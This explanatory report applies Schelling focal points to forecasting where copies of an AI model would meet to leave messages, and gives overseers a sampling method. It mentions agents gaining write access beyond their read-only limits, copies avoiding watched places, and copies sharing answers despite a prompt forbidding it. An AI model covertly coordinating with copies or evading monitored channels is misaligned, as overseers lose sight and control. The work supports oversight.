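# Predicting where copies of an AI model would meet without communicating

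## What focal points are and why copies of a model share them

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people or agents who cannot communicate each choose because they expect the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and game theorists, philosophers and psychologists have worked on it since. It also applies to AI, because companies run many copies of one model at the same time. Each copy is a running instance of the model, with the same weights (the numbers that training fixes) as the others but its own conversation. Because the same options stand out to all of them, copies with no channel between them may still leave messages at the same website, page title or file name, as agents did on the message boards that came to light in 2026. A meeting place is any place or label where copies can find each other's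 messages. An overseer (whoever is responsible for the copies, such as the model's developer, a company operating it or an outside investigator) may want to predict the likely meeting places.

### The New York question

While teaching at Yale in the 1950s, Schelling asked people, many of them students, where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two had no way to agree on a place. A large share chose the spot under the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. Schelling explained the result half a century later in an interview, *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005). Most students in New England had attended single-sex colleges, so couples met in New York, and every train from New England came in at Grand Central. When he asked later students the same question, they almost never gave that answer. The station had been salient, meaning it stood out from other places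 that would have served equally well, because of a habit the earlier students shared.

He had first thought of the puzzle on a drive across the country, after he and two friends lost each other in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon thinking separately about where to go if it happened again in another city, and that evening found that all three had chosen the main post office. Their criteria were that every city must have exactly one such place, that any police officer could give directions to it, and that public transport went there. That left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. They chose the post office because each of them had told his mother to send letters there. An outsider who knew only the criteria could have narrowed a city down to three buildings, but would have needed to know about the letters to pick the right one.

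Standard game theory gives little help with such problems. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers, 100 are matches, and every match is an equilibrium. The theory does not favour one match over another, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

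The difficulty remains even when one match is plainly better. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. Virtually everyone chooses High. But *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) explains that a player who reasons strictly from the standard assumptions has a reason to choose High only if the other player will choose it. The other player is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular. Assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose either option doesn't solve the problem. High would then be the better bet, but the other player, reasoning the same way, would choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption.

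The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that an option's salience gives me no reason to choose it unless I already expect you to choose it, and that you face the same problem with me. Geurts replies in *Common salience* (2015) that her standard of rationality is too strict, because people reason within limits and it is rational to take each other's limits into account. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute, since a regular pattern of choice is useful for prediction whether or not anyone can justify it. The harder problem for a forecaster is that salience is difficult to capture in a formula. Rasmusen points out in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* (2017) that if the possible payoffs for matching are 1, 2 and 100, the 100 stands out, but if they are 1, 99 and 100, the most distinctive is arguably the 1, which is the worst.

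### Precedent and the kinds of salience

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis combined Schelling's games with ideas from David Hume, as *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* recounts. Lewis was interested in problems that recur. Suppose a telephone call drops and both parties want exactly one of them to ring back. If the original caller rang back last time, that solution stands out because it worked before. Each party expects the other to remember it, so they repeat it, and each repetition strengthens the expectation. Precedent is the salience an option gains because others have visibly chosen it before. The option needs no other special feature, so an early chance choice can determine what everyone chooses from then on.

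Default salience is what stands out to a copy of a model from its prompt and weights alone, before it has seen anything another copy did. An overseer can study it before the copies start work. Precedent, by contrast, begins only when one copy comes across a trace of another, so the overseer has to know what traces there are to forecast it.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) distinguished three kinds of salience in *The Nature of Salience*. An option has primary salience for me if I would pick it with nothing at stake. It has secondary salience if I expect you would pick it. It has what they named Schelling salience if a good rule for coordinating would single it out, whatever either of us likes.

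To separate these, they asked two groups the same open questions. One group could answer freely. Each person in the other group learned that they had a randomly assigned partner in the room, whom they would never identify, and that the aim was to match that partner's answer. The answers below come from Geurts, except for the last row, which is from Rasmusen.

| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match a partner |
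|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6% | rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3% |
| Any colour | blue 38.6%, red 33.0% | red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 1 4.5% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4% |
| Any day of the year | 25 December 6% | 25 December 44% |

When people tried to match each other's choice of flower, they picked the existing favourite even more often. But for colours, numbers and years, the most common answer changed, so predictions based on people's free choices would have been wrong. Red overtook blue. The number 1, which few people named when choosing freely, became the most common number by a wide margin. The most common year, also by a wide margin, became 1990, presumably because it was the current year.

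### Two explanations of success

Cognitive hierarchy theory explains coordination by levels of reasoning about the other player. A player at the lowest level picks whatever comes to mind. A player one level up guesses what the lowest-level player would pick and picks that, and players at higher levels reason about the levels beneath them. Success then depends on people having similar first inclinations and guessing them correctly. The switch from blue to red is hard to explain this way, but it does not refute the theory, because people may have been wrong about which colour others prefer.

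Colman and Gold describe the ordinary player in game theory as asking "What do I want?" and a team reasoner as asking "What do we want?" and then what their own part in it is. In Hi-Lo, team reasoning leads both players to choose High. It helps less when all the matches are equally good, and Colman and Gold accept that it may not be feasible without a uniquely best outcome. One solution is for the players to compare rules instead of options. The rule "name the smallest positive whole number" leads everyone who thinks of it to 1, while "name a lucky number" leaves several candidates, so a pair does better with the first rule even if both players like 7.

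Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two accounts against each other in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants chose from fixed sets of answers and were told either to pick an option, to guess what a partner would pick, or to coordinate with a partner. If people reason by levels, as in cognitive hierarchy theory, the coordinating answers should follow the guesses. If they reason as a team, the coordinating answers can move to an option that hardly anyone picks or guesses, provided it is the easiest to single out. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so it seems that people can do both and that the task affects which they do.

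Both explanations leave open which features single an option out. Sarit Kraus and colleagues, who wanted to program machines to use focal points, proposed four cues in 2000:

- uniqueness: the only option that has some property, such as the one red square among blue ones;
- uniqueness complement: the only option that lacks a property all the others have;
- centrality: the option in the middle, or the one around which the rest are symmetrical;
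- extremeness: the first, last, largest or smallest.

Aharon and colleagues had a language model sort the human answers from Amsterdam and Nottingham by these cues. In Amsterdam, people who were picking or guessing tended towards extreme options, while those trying to coordinate shifted towards the uniqueness complement and matched more often. Team reasoning predicts this kind of shift. In Nottingham, people used every cue except the uniqueness complement.

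Cues such as extremeness and centrality are better at producing candidates than at choosing between them. When the task is to pick a number from 1 to 100, extremeness favours both 1 and 100, and centrality favours 50. Forecasting which candidate will be picked requires counting how often each one is chosen.

### Match probability

The natural measure of convergence is the match probability, the chance that two copies choosing independently pick the same option. If the options attract shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on of all choices, both copies land on the first with probability p₁ × p₁, on the second with probability p₂ × p₂, and so on down the list. Adding these up gives

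match probability = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose copies need a file name for the notes they leave each other, and 60% choose "notes", 30% "log" and 10% "messages". The probability that two copies choose the same name is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Three equally popular names would give 0.33.

The formula needs a correction for small samples, because a copy cannot be paired with itself. Experimenters use the coordination index, which counts matching pairs directly. If ten copies split six, three and one over the three names, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, of which 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 match, so the index is 0.40. The uncorrected formula gives 0.46, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows. Some experimenters also multiply the index by the number of options, which makes it easier to compare questions with few and many answers. A value near 1 then means the copies did no better than chance.

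The same arithmetic shows how much trying to match helped in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues. For the positive numbers, the four answers that Geurts lists contributed about 0.03 to the match probability when people answered freely and about 0.21 when they were trying to match.

### What copies have in common

Two copies of a model have far more in common than two strangers in New York, who more or less share a culture. The copies have identical weights, so they have the same training and the same learned associations between tasks and likely page titles. They usually share most of their prompt as well, because an operator who launches a swarm (many copies or agents running at the same time on the same or similar tasks) tends to give them all the same instructions and tools. Even without aiming to meet, they may make the same choice far more often than people do. Aharon and colleagues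 found that models from one family coordinate better than mixed groups because their outputs vary less.

Copies of a model can make different choices for two reasons. The first is random sampling. A language model produces text piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software that runs the model usually draws one at random in proportion to these probabilities, so two copies with the same prompt can give different answers. The second is private context, which includes the files a copy has opened, the errors it has run into, and its share of the work.

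Context can matter as much as sampling. Suppose half the copies are repairing software and choose "log" 80% of the time and "notes" 20%, while the other half are writing reports and have the opposite preference. Two copies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 if they are on the same kind of task, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 if they are on different kinds. Pooling all the answers would show an even split between the two names and give a match probability of 0.5, which is correct for a randomly chosen pair but not for a pair whose tasks are known.

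An overseer with access to the model can start fresh copies, ask them the question and count their answers, whereas Schelling's outsider could not rerun the afternoon with the same three friends. The experiment with the two groups suggests asking copies both to choose a file name and to choose one that would help them find each other, since their answers may differ.

The overseer wants to use the count to make a short list of places to close or watch. Nobody can do this for every place on the internet, but ten or a hundred may be feasible. Such a list can be measured by the share of choices it covers or by the share of meetings, and the two differ. In the file-name example, a list with only "notes" on it covers 60% of the choices but 78% of the meetings between two copies (0.36 out of 0.46), because popular places account for a disproportionate share of matches. Adding "log" raises the figures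 to 90% and 98%. The overseer therefore needs to know which places cover the largest share of the meetings for a list of a given length, and how large that share is. This depends heavily on how concentrated the choices are. If a thousand page titles were equally likely, the best possible list of ten would cover only 1% of the choices and 1% of the meetings.

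## How often copies make the same choice in experiments

Several recent experiments have asked language models questions that have no right answer and counted how often two answers match. In the most direct comparison, two copies of one model gave the same answer 58% of the time when they had no reason to match, compared with 14% for two people.

### Multiple-choice questions

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. Each question had a short list of options, each worth a certain number of points. Aharon and colleagues shuffled every list into three orders and asked each question 30 times per order, for a total of 90 runs per question.

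The models had the same three instructions as the people: "pick", "guess" and "coordinate". For the last two, the partner was another language model.

Each score below is a coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so random choice would score 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options would score 5. The Llama column pools three models from Meta, and the Qwen column pools two from Alibaba.

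| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People who were just picking agreed hardly more often than chance, while the models agreed about twice as often as chance. When people tried to match, they closed most of the gap with the models. Aharon and colleagues go further, writing that people clearly outperform the models in Nottingham, even when the models come from one family. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, in which Llama is ahead of people and Qwen is about level with them. Their main comparison pools seven models, including two from OpenAI that the table leaves out, and mixing models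 lowers agreement. It seems safest to say that the models lose most of their lead in Nottingham and do badly on particular questions.

One of those questions offers champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models leaned towards chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when they weren't trying to match. Another question offers the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

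An overseer who predicts copies' choices by asking what would stand out to a person can go wrong. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, the Nottingham "coordinate" score was 0.87 lower than for people alone. The model's own answers are a better guide to what its copies will choose than the overseer's intuition.

More reasoning didn't reliably increase agreement either. GPT-oss can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort, and the higher settings sometimes lowered agreement. The model often wrote a long justification and then took the first option on the list. Because the lists were in random order, this habit made copies less likely to agree. Copies that read the same web page or directory listing would see the options in the same order, so the same habit would lead them to the same choice.

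### Open questions

Copies looking for a place to leave a message may have no list to choose from and have to think of a name themselves. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this by putting 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world", to 16 models and 301 people in the United States. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of three instructions, always in a fresh conversation. One instruction was only to give a valid answer, another offered a reward for matching a partner, and the third offered a reward for differing from the partner. The measure is again the coordination index, here called the agreement rate.

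| Pair | No reward for matching | Matching rewarded | Differing rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

For each of the 16 models, answers from the same model matched more often than answers from different people did, under all three instructions. With no reward for matching, the match rate was 92% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, 89% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 28% for a small DeepSeek model. Agreement also varied by question. Across all the models, 92% of the cars named were Toyotas, but only 23% of the months named were January, the most common choice. An average over models and questions therefore won't tell an overseer much about one model choosing one kind of name. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025, and developers have since replaced many of these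 models.

The last column matters if copies try to avoid the obvious place, for instance because they suspect that someone is watching it. Copies rewarded for differing still matched 27% of the time, even though most models could list close to 100 valid cities when asked. Copies told to write out such a list and then choose from it at random matched only 12% of the time. So copies that avoid the most obvious place may still end up together at a less obvious one, though this varies by model. When copies were rewarded for differing, their match rate ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma, which barely responded to the rewards.

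Ballestero and colleagues then varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Raising it lowered agreement under all three instructions, and lowering it raised agreement. Even at the highest temperature, copies rewarded for matching matched more often than people did. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points. Giving each copy a different persona, with its own age, occupation and education, lowered agreement, but it stayed well above the human level. Of the conditions tested, the personas come closest to the private context that separates copies in real use. In the main experiment every copy saw the same prompt, so its figures probably overstate how often copies with different files and tasks would agree.

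Copies would probably also meet less often in practice because a file system doesn't treat similar names as the same. Before counting matches, Ballestero and colleagues corrected spelling and merged singular with plural forms and alternative names for the same thing. Two copies that chose "note" and "notes" would therefore count as agreeing in the experiment, but they would not find each other's files unless one of them searched.

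### Longer answers

Studies of creative writing also find that models repeat themselves, but they usually measure how similar answers are, which is less useful for predicting whether copies would choose the same meeting place. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared the embeddings. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

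Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original answers did so two or three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for these shared features, but nobody has compared it with how much people repeat each other when answering the same requests.

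Counting ideas is more useful for a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that contained a single metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so two of them drawn at random would both be rivers about 72% of the time. The rest were spread over many rarer comparisons. If page titles follow the same pattern, watching one title would catch most meetings, and each further title would add little. However, time was an unusually favourable case because its answers were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

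### Different models and unfamiliar partners

An overseer may be responsible for only some of the agents that could meet, so it also matters how often different companies' models match. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small test posted on the forum LessWrong, compared models from five companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each answered 75 short prompts and scored a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. The models averaged 1.64 to 1.84 points per prompt, out of a possible 4, so a pair of models matched on about 43% of the prompts on average.

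All five models named 7 as a number between 1 and 10. More surprisingly, all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four of the five gave Springfield as a minor town in the USA. They agreed less often on vaguer prompts, including several where the author had expected full agreement, such as "an island". When asked for an AI model, Grok answered "Grok". The test had no human comparison and one person chose the prompts, but its result is in line with the 52% that Ballestero and colleagues found for different models rewarded for matching.

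Models also seem to differ less in their ability to coordinate than in their willingness to cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 standard games. Their coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain by betraying the other, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Many of the games ran for several rounds, so the players, unlike copies choosing a first meeting place, could learn from each other's earlier moves.

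Choosing the same name is easy because both agents have to do the same thing. Coordination is harder when one agent has to send a signal and the other has to interpret it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall and show Bob the animal, or she can switch a light on or off for free. The light works if both players take "on" to mean the same animal, but the rules don't specify which. With an unknown partner, the best choice is to remove the wall, which leaves the pair with 5 points.

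Most of the models took the risk of signalling with the light. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat and so did well with its own copies. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Results got worse when Hayler and colleagues told each model that its partner was an identical copy, although this information should have helped if the model had a stable idea of the natural meaning. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of games to about 5%. In the rest, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal. More reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

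Newer models may no longer fail in these ways. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same problem as coding agents, which write a strategy as a program, run it and revise it. Each run started in a fresh workspace with no access to the others, and the agent was told to write a strategy that would work with partners produced independently. In Yokai, a cooperative card game, GPT-6 Astra's strategies scored 7.5 when paired with themselves and 7.3 when paired with strategies from its other runs. Players trained by a standard method, in which they practice only with themselves, also scored 7.5 when paired with themselves but 1.6 when paired with players from other runs. The agents' strategies also worked well with those of agents built on other companies' models.

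Chirra and colleagues gave their agents a clear goal and the means to test ideas. Copies that come across a shared website in the middle of a task may have neither, but an overseer still shouldn't count on them failing to understand each other. A meeting place that holds text is easier to communicate through than the light, because a copy that finds the right page can read what another has written in plain English.

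### Habit or coordination

One reader of the LessWrong test objected that the matches showed "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". On this view, the models had learned similar patterns and would have given similar answers even without a partner. The author replied that the models clearly understood the game, and quoted some of Claude's reasoning in which it looked for a "schelling point answer". He had not run the same prompts without telling the models to match, but agreed that it would be interesting to do so.

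Ballestero and colleagues did have that comparison. Rewarding copies for matching raised their agreement from 58% to 72%, so the agreement didn't come only from habit. This increase understates the effect, because only the instruction that rewarded matching also told models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that phrase to the plain instruction, agreement fell to 45% for the 14 models that were still available. Those 14 models agreed about 73% of the time when matching was rewarded, so trying to match raised agreement by about 28 percentage points. With the reward, far more of the models' written reasoning was also about what a partner would choose or which answer was uniquely obvious.

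So the objection is wrong as a general claim, though habit still accounts for most of the agreement between copies. Copies with no reason to match reach more than half of the agreement they reach when they try, while people reach less than half. The multiple-choice results are similar. Going from "pick" to "coordinate" raised the Llama and Qwen scores by 0.15 to 0.29, and people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham.

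An overseer can use either source of agreement, but the balance between them affects how to collect samples. If an instruction to match hardly changes a model's answers, ordinary samples are enough to find its focal points, and records of its past work may be enough too. An unchanged rate of agreement doesn't show that the answers are unchanged, because a model could choose one name 80% of the time when working alone and a different name 80% of the time when trying to meet. A forecast from ordinary samples would then predict the wrong place.

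An overseer who lists only the most common free answers could miss the answers models give when they are rewarded for matching. In the published lists of most common answers, which pool all 16 models, the top answer changed on 6 of the 12 questions when models were rewarded for matching. The last two columns below give the share of matching answers that an overseer would have covered by listing the most common free answer or the five most common.

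| Question | Favourite, free choice | Favourite, matching rewarded | Covered by top free answer | Covered by top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) | 14% | 100% |
| City | Tokyo (45%) | Paris (53%) | 8% | at least 71% |
| Letter | A (27%) | E (50%) | 46% | 100% |
| Shape | triangle (38%) | circle (63%) | 13% | 100% |
| Disease | diabetes (29%) | influenza (33%) | 18% | at least 62% |
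| Character trait | empathy (28%) | honesty (57%) | 12% | at least 91% |

On the six questions where the favourite changed when copies tried to match, the most common free answer alone would have been a poor forecast. A list of the five most common free answers does much better, because the winning answer is usually one that some copies already give freely. The main exception is New York, which drew 27% of the matching answers for city but was not among the top five free answers. On the other six questions the favourite stayed the same, and on some of them free answers would have been a very good forecast. Toyota's share rose from 92% to 98%, and another favourite's rose from 71% to 95%. The lists combine answers from 16 models, so a single model could be easier or harder to forecast.

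Free choices better predict when copies will use the same file name by accident. For copies that are trying to be found, answers given in order to match are a better guide. The samples should also use the same reasoning settings as the copies at work, because agreement fell so far when models thought before choosing freely. None of these questions was about where to leave a message. *More than Independent* (2026) comes closer, because its copies can leave each other notes on a shared wiki.

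## Drawing up a forecast of likely meeting places

A forecast of meeting places is a ranked list of places, with an estimate of the share of copies that will choose each one. An overseer can draw one up in five steps:

1. List everything that two copies would have to agree on to find each other.
2. List the places that the copies can reach and write to.
3. Run the model many times with its real prompt and tools, and record what it chooses.
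4. Merge different spellings only where the place itself treats them as the same.
5. Rank the options by share.

### What copies must agree on

Two copies that both decide to leave a note on a wiki can still miss each other. They need to pick the same wiki and page, and they may also need to look at the right time and interpret what they find in the same way. Which of these matter depends on the place. Timing hardly matters on a wiki that keeps every edit, but it does in a chat room that shows only new messages. Wording matters if the message is in code, and much less if it is in plain English. The page name matters unless the site has a search box or a list of pages that a copy can use to find the note.

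Suppose two copies choose the same site 60% of the time and, when they do, the same page name 50% of the time. They meet 30% of the time if they have to guess the page name, and up to 60% if the site lists its pages. The overseer should record the site and the page name together, because a copy may well use one page name on a wiki and a different one in a code repository.

In *More than Independent*, Tan and colleagues set up a game in which copies had to agree only on the page name. The copies took a quiz on the share of workers with construction jobs in four US states. Each copy had private notes with half of the answers. Every copy could write to a shared wiki, but the prompt forbade sharing answers. The wiki had no search and no page list, so a copy could open a page only by typing its exact title. The table shows the titles that copies of two models chose in the first round, before they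 had read anything on the wiki.

| Title, after the name of the state | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| construction occupation share | 51.3% | 0% |
| construction share | 12.3% | 0% |
| Construction Share | 11.6% | 23.6% |
| Construction Employment Share | 3.5% | 76.4% |
| Ten other titles | 21.4% | 0% |

Two Qwen copies picked the same title with probability 0.30, and two Gemma copies with probability 0.64. Qwen's most common choice repeats the wording of the question. Only the state's name in the title changes from question to question, so one line of a forecast can cover fifty pages.

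There is less evidence on which site copies would choose. *AI Agents Know Where to Find Each Other on the Web* (Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this directly with the Schelling Atlas. According to Tan and colleagues, the Atlas gives agents web access but no meeting place, and maps where groups of 2, 3 and 10 meet.

### What copies can reach

The overseer can't rely on the access rules to know where copies can write. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., collusion.wiki, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They gained write access through GET requests, which browsers normally use to fetch pages but some sites also accept as a way to save text. A safer method is to try writing to each candidate meeting place from inside the copies' sandbox (the closed computing environment they work in), then try reading the text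 from a second sandbox. The candidates should include internal systems, such as package registries and shared folders, as well as public websites.

If a popular choice is unreachable, removing it and scaling up the other shares can give a wrong forecast. Suppose half the copies would choose a site that the sandbox blocks. Scaling up is right only if this half would spread over the remaining places in proportion to their popularity, but nearly all of it might go to the second choice. Running the model with the site blocked shows where those copies go.

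### Running the model

The runs should match the real work as closely as possible, because small changes to the prompt can alter the choices a lot. In the quiz game, each copy's notes listed the answers it needed and two states that never came up. When Tan and colleagues removed one of these two states, the share of Qwen3-8B's copies choosing the most common title rose from 46.5% to 61.5%. Removing the rule against sharing answers raised the chance from 0.27 to 0.53 that a copy looked under the title where another had written. An overseer who left out a seemingly irrelevant line of the prompt could therefore get quite different shares.

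How the model is served may also matter. Copies of Qwen3-32B used an answer from another copy's page in 3.1% of opportunities when they ran on the researchers' own hardware, and in 9.2% when they ran on a commercial host that stored the weights at lower precision. The two versions scored almost the same on a standard knowledge test, so such a test would not have revealed the difference.

To forecast default salience, the overseer must also empty the meeting places before each run. Otherwise later runs will find what earlier ones wrote, and the overseer will be measuring the effect of precedent. Test runs should also use a private replica of a site, because a test note left on the real site could attract the working copies there.

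The overseer needs to sample where copies look as well as where they write, because a copy receives a message only if it looks where another copy wrote it. In the quiz game, two Gemma copies wrote to the same title with probability 0.64, while a copy looking for an answer matched a writer's title slightly less often, with probability 0.58.

Some models also post so rarely that they leave few choices to count. Copies of Qwen3-32B that held an answer posted it in 3% to 7% of rounds, compared with 86% to 96% for the 4B and 8B models. If 5% of runs produce a note, collecting 150 notes takes about 3,000 runs. The forecast should also include the low posting rate, since copies that never post can't meet through a page.

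### Merging and ranking the answers

Whether two spellings count as the same option depends on the software that runs the meeting place. The wiki in the quiz game was case-sensitive, so "construction share" and "Construction Share" led to different pages. An overseer who merged them would estimate that a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy choose the same title at least 8.3% of the time, when the real figure is 5.4%. On a site that ignores capitals, counting them separately would make the estimate too low. An overseer can check by typing both versions into the site and seeing whether the same page opens.

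After merging, the overseer ranks the options by the share of runs that chose each one. The list should also include the total number of runs, the settings and the date. Recording this before the copies start work lets the overseer score the forecast later.

### How many runs are enough

If copies choose an option with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the overseer needs enough runs to bring this below 0.05. For an option with a 2% share, 149 runs are enough, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. Dividing 3 by the share gives a quick approximation of the number of runs needed.

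| Share of the option | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures are for one particular option. If there are twenty options with a 1% share each, 299 runs will include all twenty only about 36% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing every one requires about 600 runs.

Ranking rare options takes more runs than finding them. With 100 runs, an option with a 20% share comes out ahead of one with a 10% share about 97% of the time. Ranking a 2% option above a 1% option equally reliably takes about a thousand runs. The exact order of the rare options matters little unless the overseer can watch only a few of them.

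An overseer doesn't know in advance how many options there are, but can estimate what share of choices the sample has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

share not yet seen ≈ number of options seen exactly once ÷ number of runs

This works because an answer taken at random from the sample will be missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The proportion of such answers is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next run will produce something new. If 12 options occur only once in 200 runs, about 6% of future choices will be places not yet on the list.

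The estimate applies only to choices made in the situation that the overseer sampled. Gemma's copies used only two title patterns in about 1,400 first-round titles, so there was almost nothing left to discover with that prompt, but this is little evidence of which titles they would choose with another one. Three hundred runs of a single task have the same weakness, so it is better to spread them over the kinds of task that the copies will do. Even an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the list is complete, since a very rare option can easily be absent from the whole sample.

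### Covering choices and covering meetings

Suppose the runs show that 50% of copies choose one place, 20% a second and 10% a third, while twenty other places attract 1% each. The match probability is

0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.302

The most popular place accounts for half of the choices but contributes 0.25 of this 0.302, or about 83% of the meetings between pairs.

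| Places on the list | Choices covered | Meetings between pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 83% |
| First two | 70% | 96% |
| First three | 80% | 99% |
| All 23 | 100% | 100% |

If only two copies are running, an overseer with these numbers could reasonably list just the three most popular places, because the other twenty together account for less than 1% of the meetings. A small sample would also be enough, since thirty runs would nearly always put the most popular place at the top of the list. After 100 runs, seven or eight of the twenty rare places would typically still be missing. The Good-Turing estimate of their share of choices would correctly be about 7%, but they would account for only about 0.2% of the meetings.

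With 1,000 copies, the rare places begin to matter because about ten copies choose each of them. There is a 99% chance that all twenty get at least two copies each. If the overseer closes or watches only the first three places, about 200 copies remain in groups of around ten, and almost all of them meet another copy. The list still covers 99% of pairs, because the 500 copies at the most popular place form so many. That figure is misleading if the overseer is worried that a copy will find even one other copy with a useful answer.

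The overseer should settle how many copies will run before deciding how many samples to collect. For two copies, a few dozen samples will find the place that matters most. For 1,000 copies, the forecast needs to include places that 1% of copies would choose, and finding all of those takes about 600 samples.

### Asking the model what it would do

Hundreds of runs with real tools can be expensive, and a cheaper alternative is to ask the model where it would leave a message. For a short answer given without any context, this is almost the same as running it, since a model asked what city it would name can simply name one. The question is harder if the choice would come at the end of a long task, because the model has to predict what it would do after reading files and running into errors it hasn't seen.

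*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. The researchers asked each model about a property of the answer it would give, such as the second letter of the next word. Before training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common response. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. After this, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it.

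The trained models were also better at estimating shares, which a forecast of meeting places requires. On one set of questions, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while a model trained to predict Llama still had an error of 21.3. But the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also didn't clearly improve their ability to coordinate with copies of themselves. Binder and colleagues pointed out that anyone who wants to know what a model does in a situation can run it in that situation.

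Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model may predict itself best merely because no other model is as similar to it. They tested 21 open models on grammar and on predicting the next word, without special training. They compared each model's answers to questions such as "is this sentence grammatical?" with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. After accounting for similarity, the researchers found that models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. A model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, at most 0.25.

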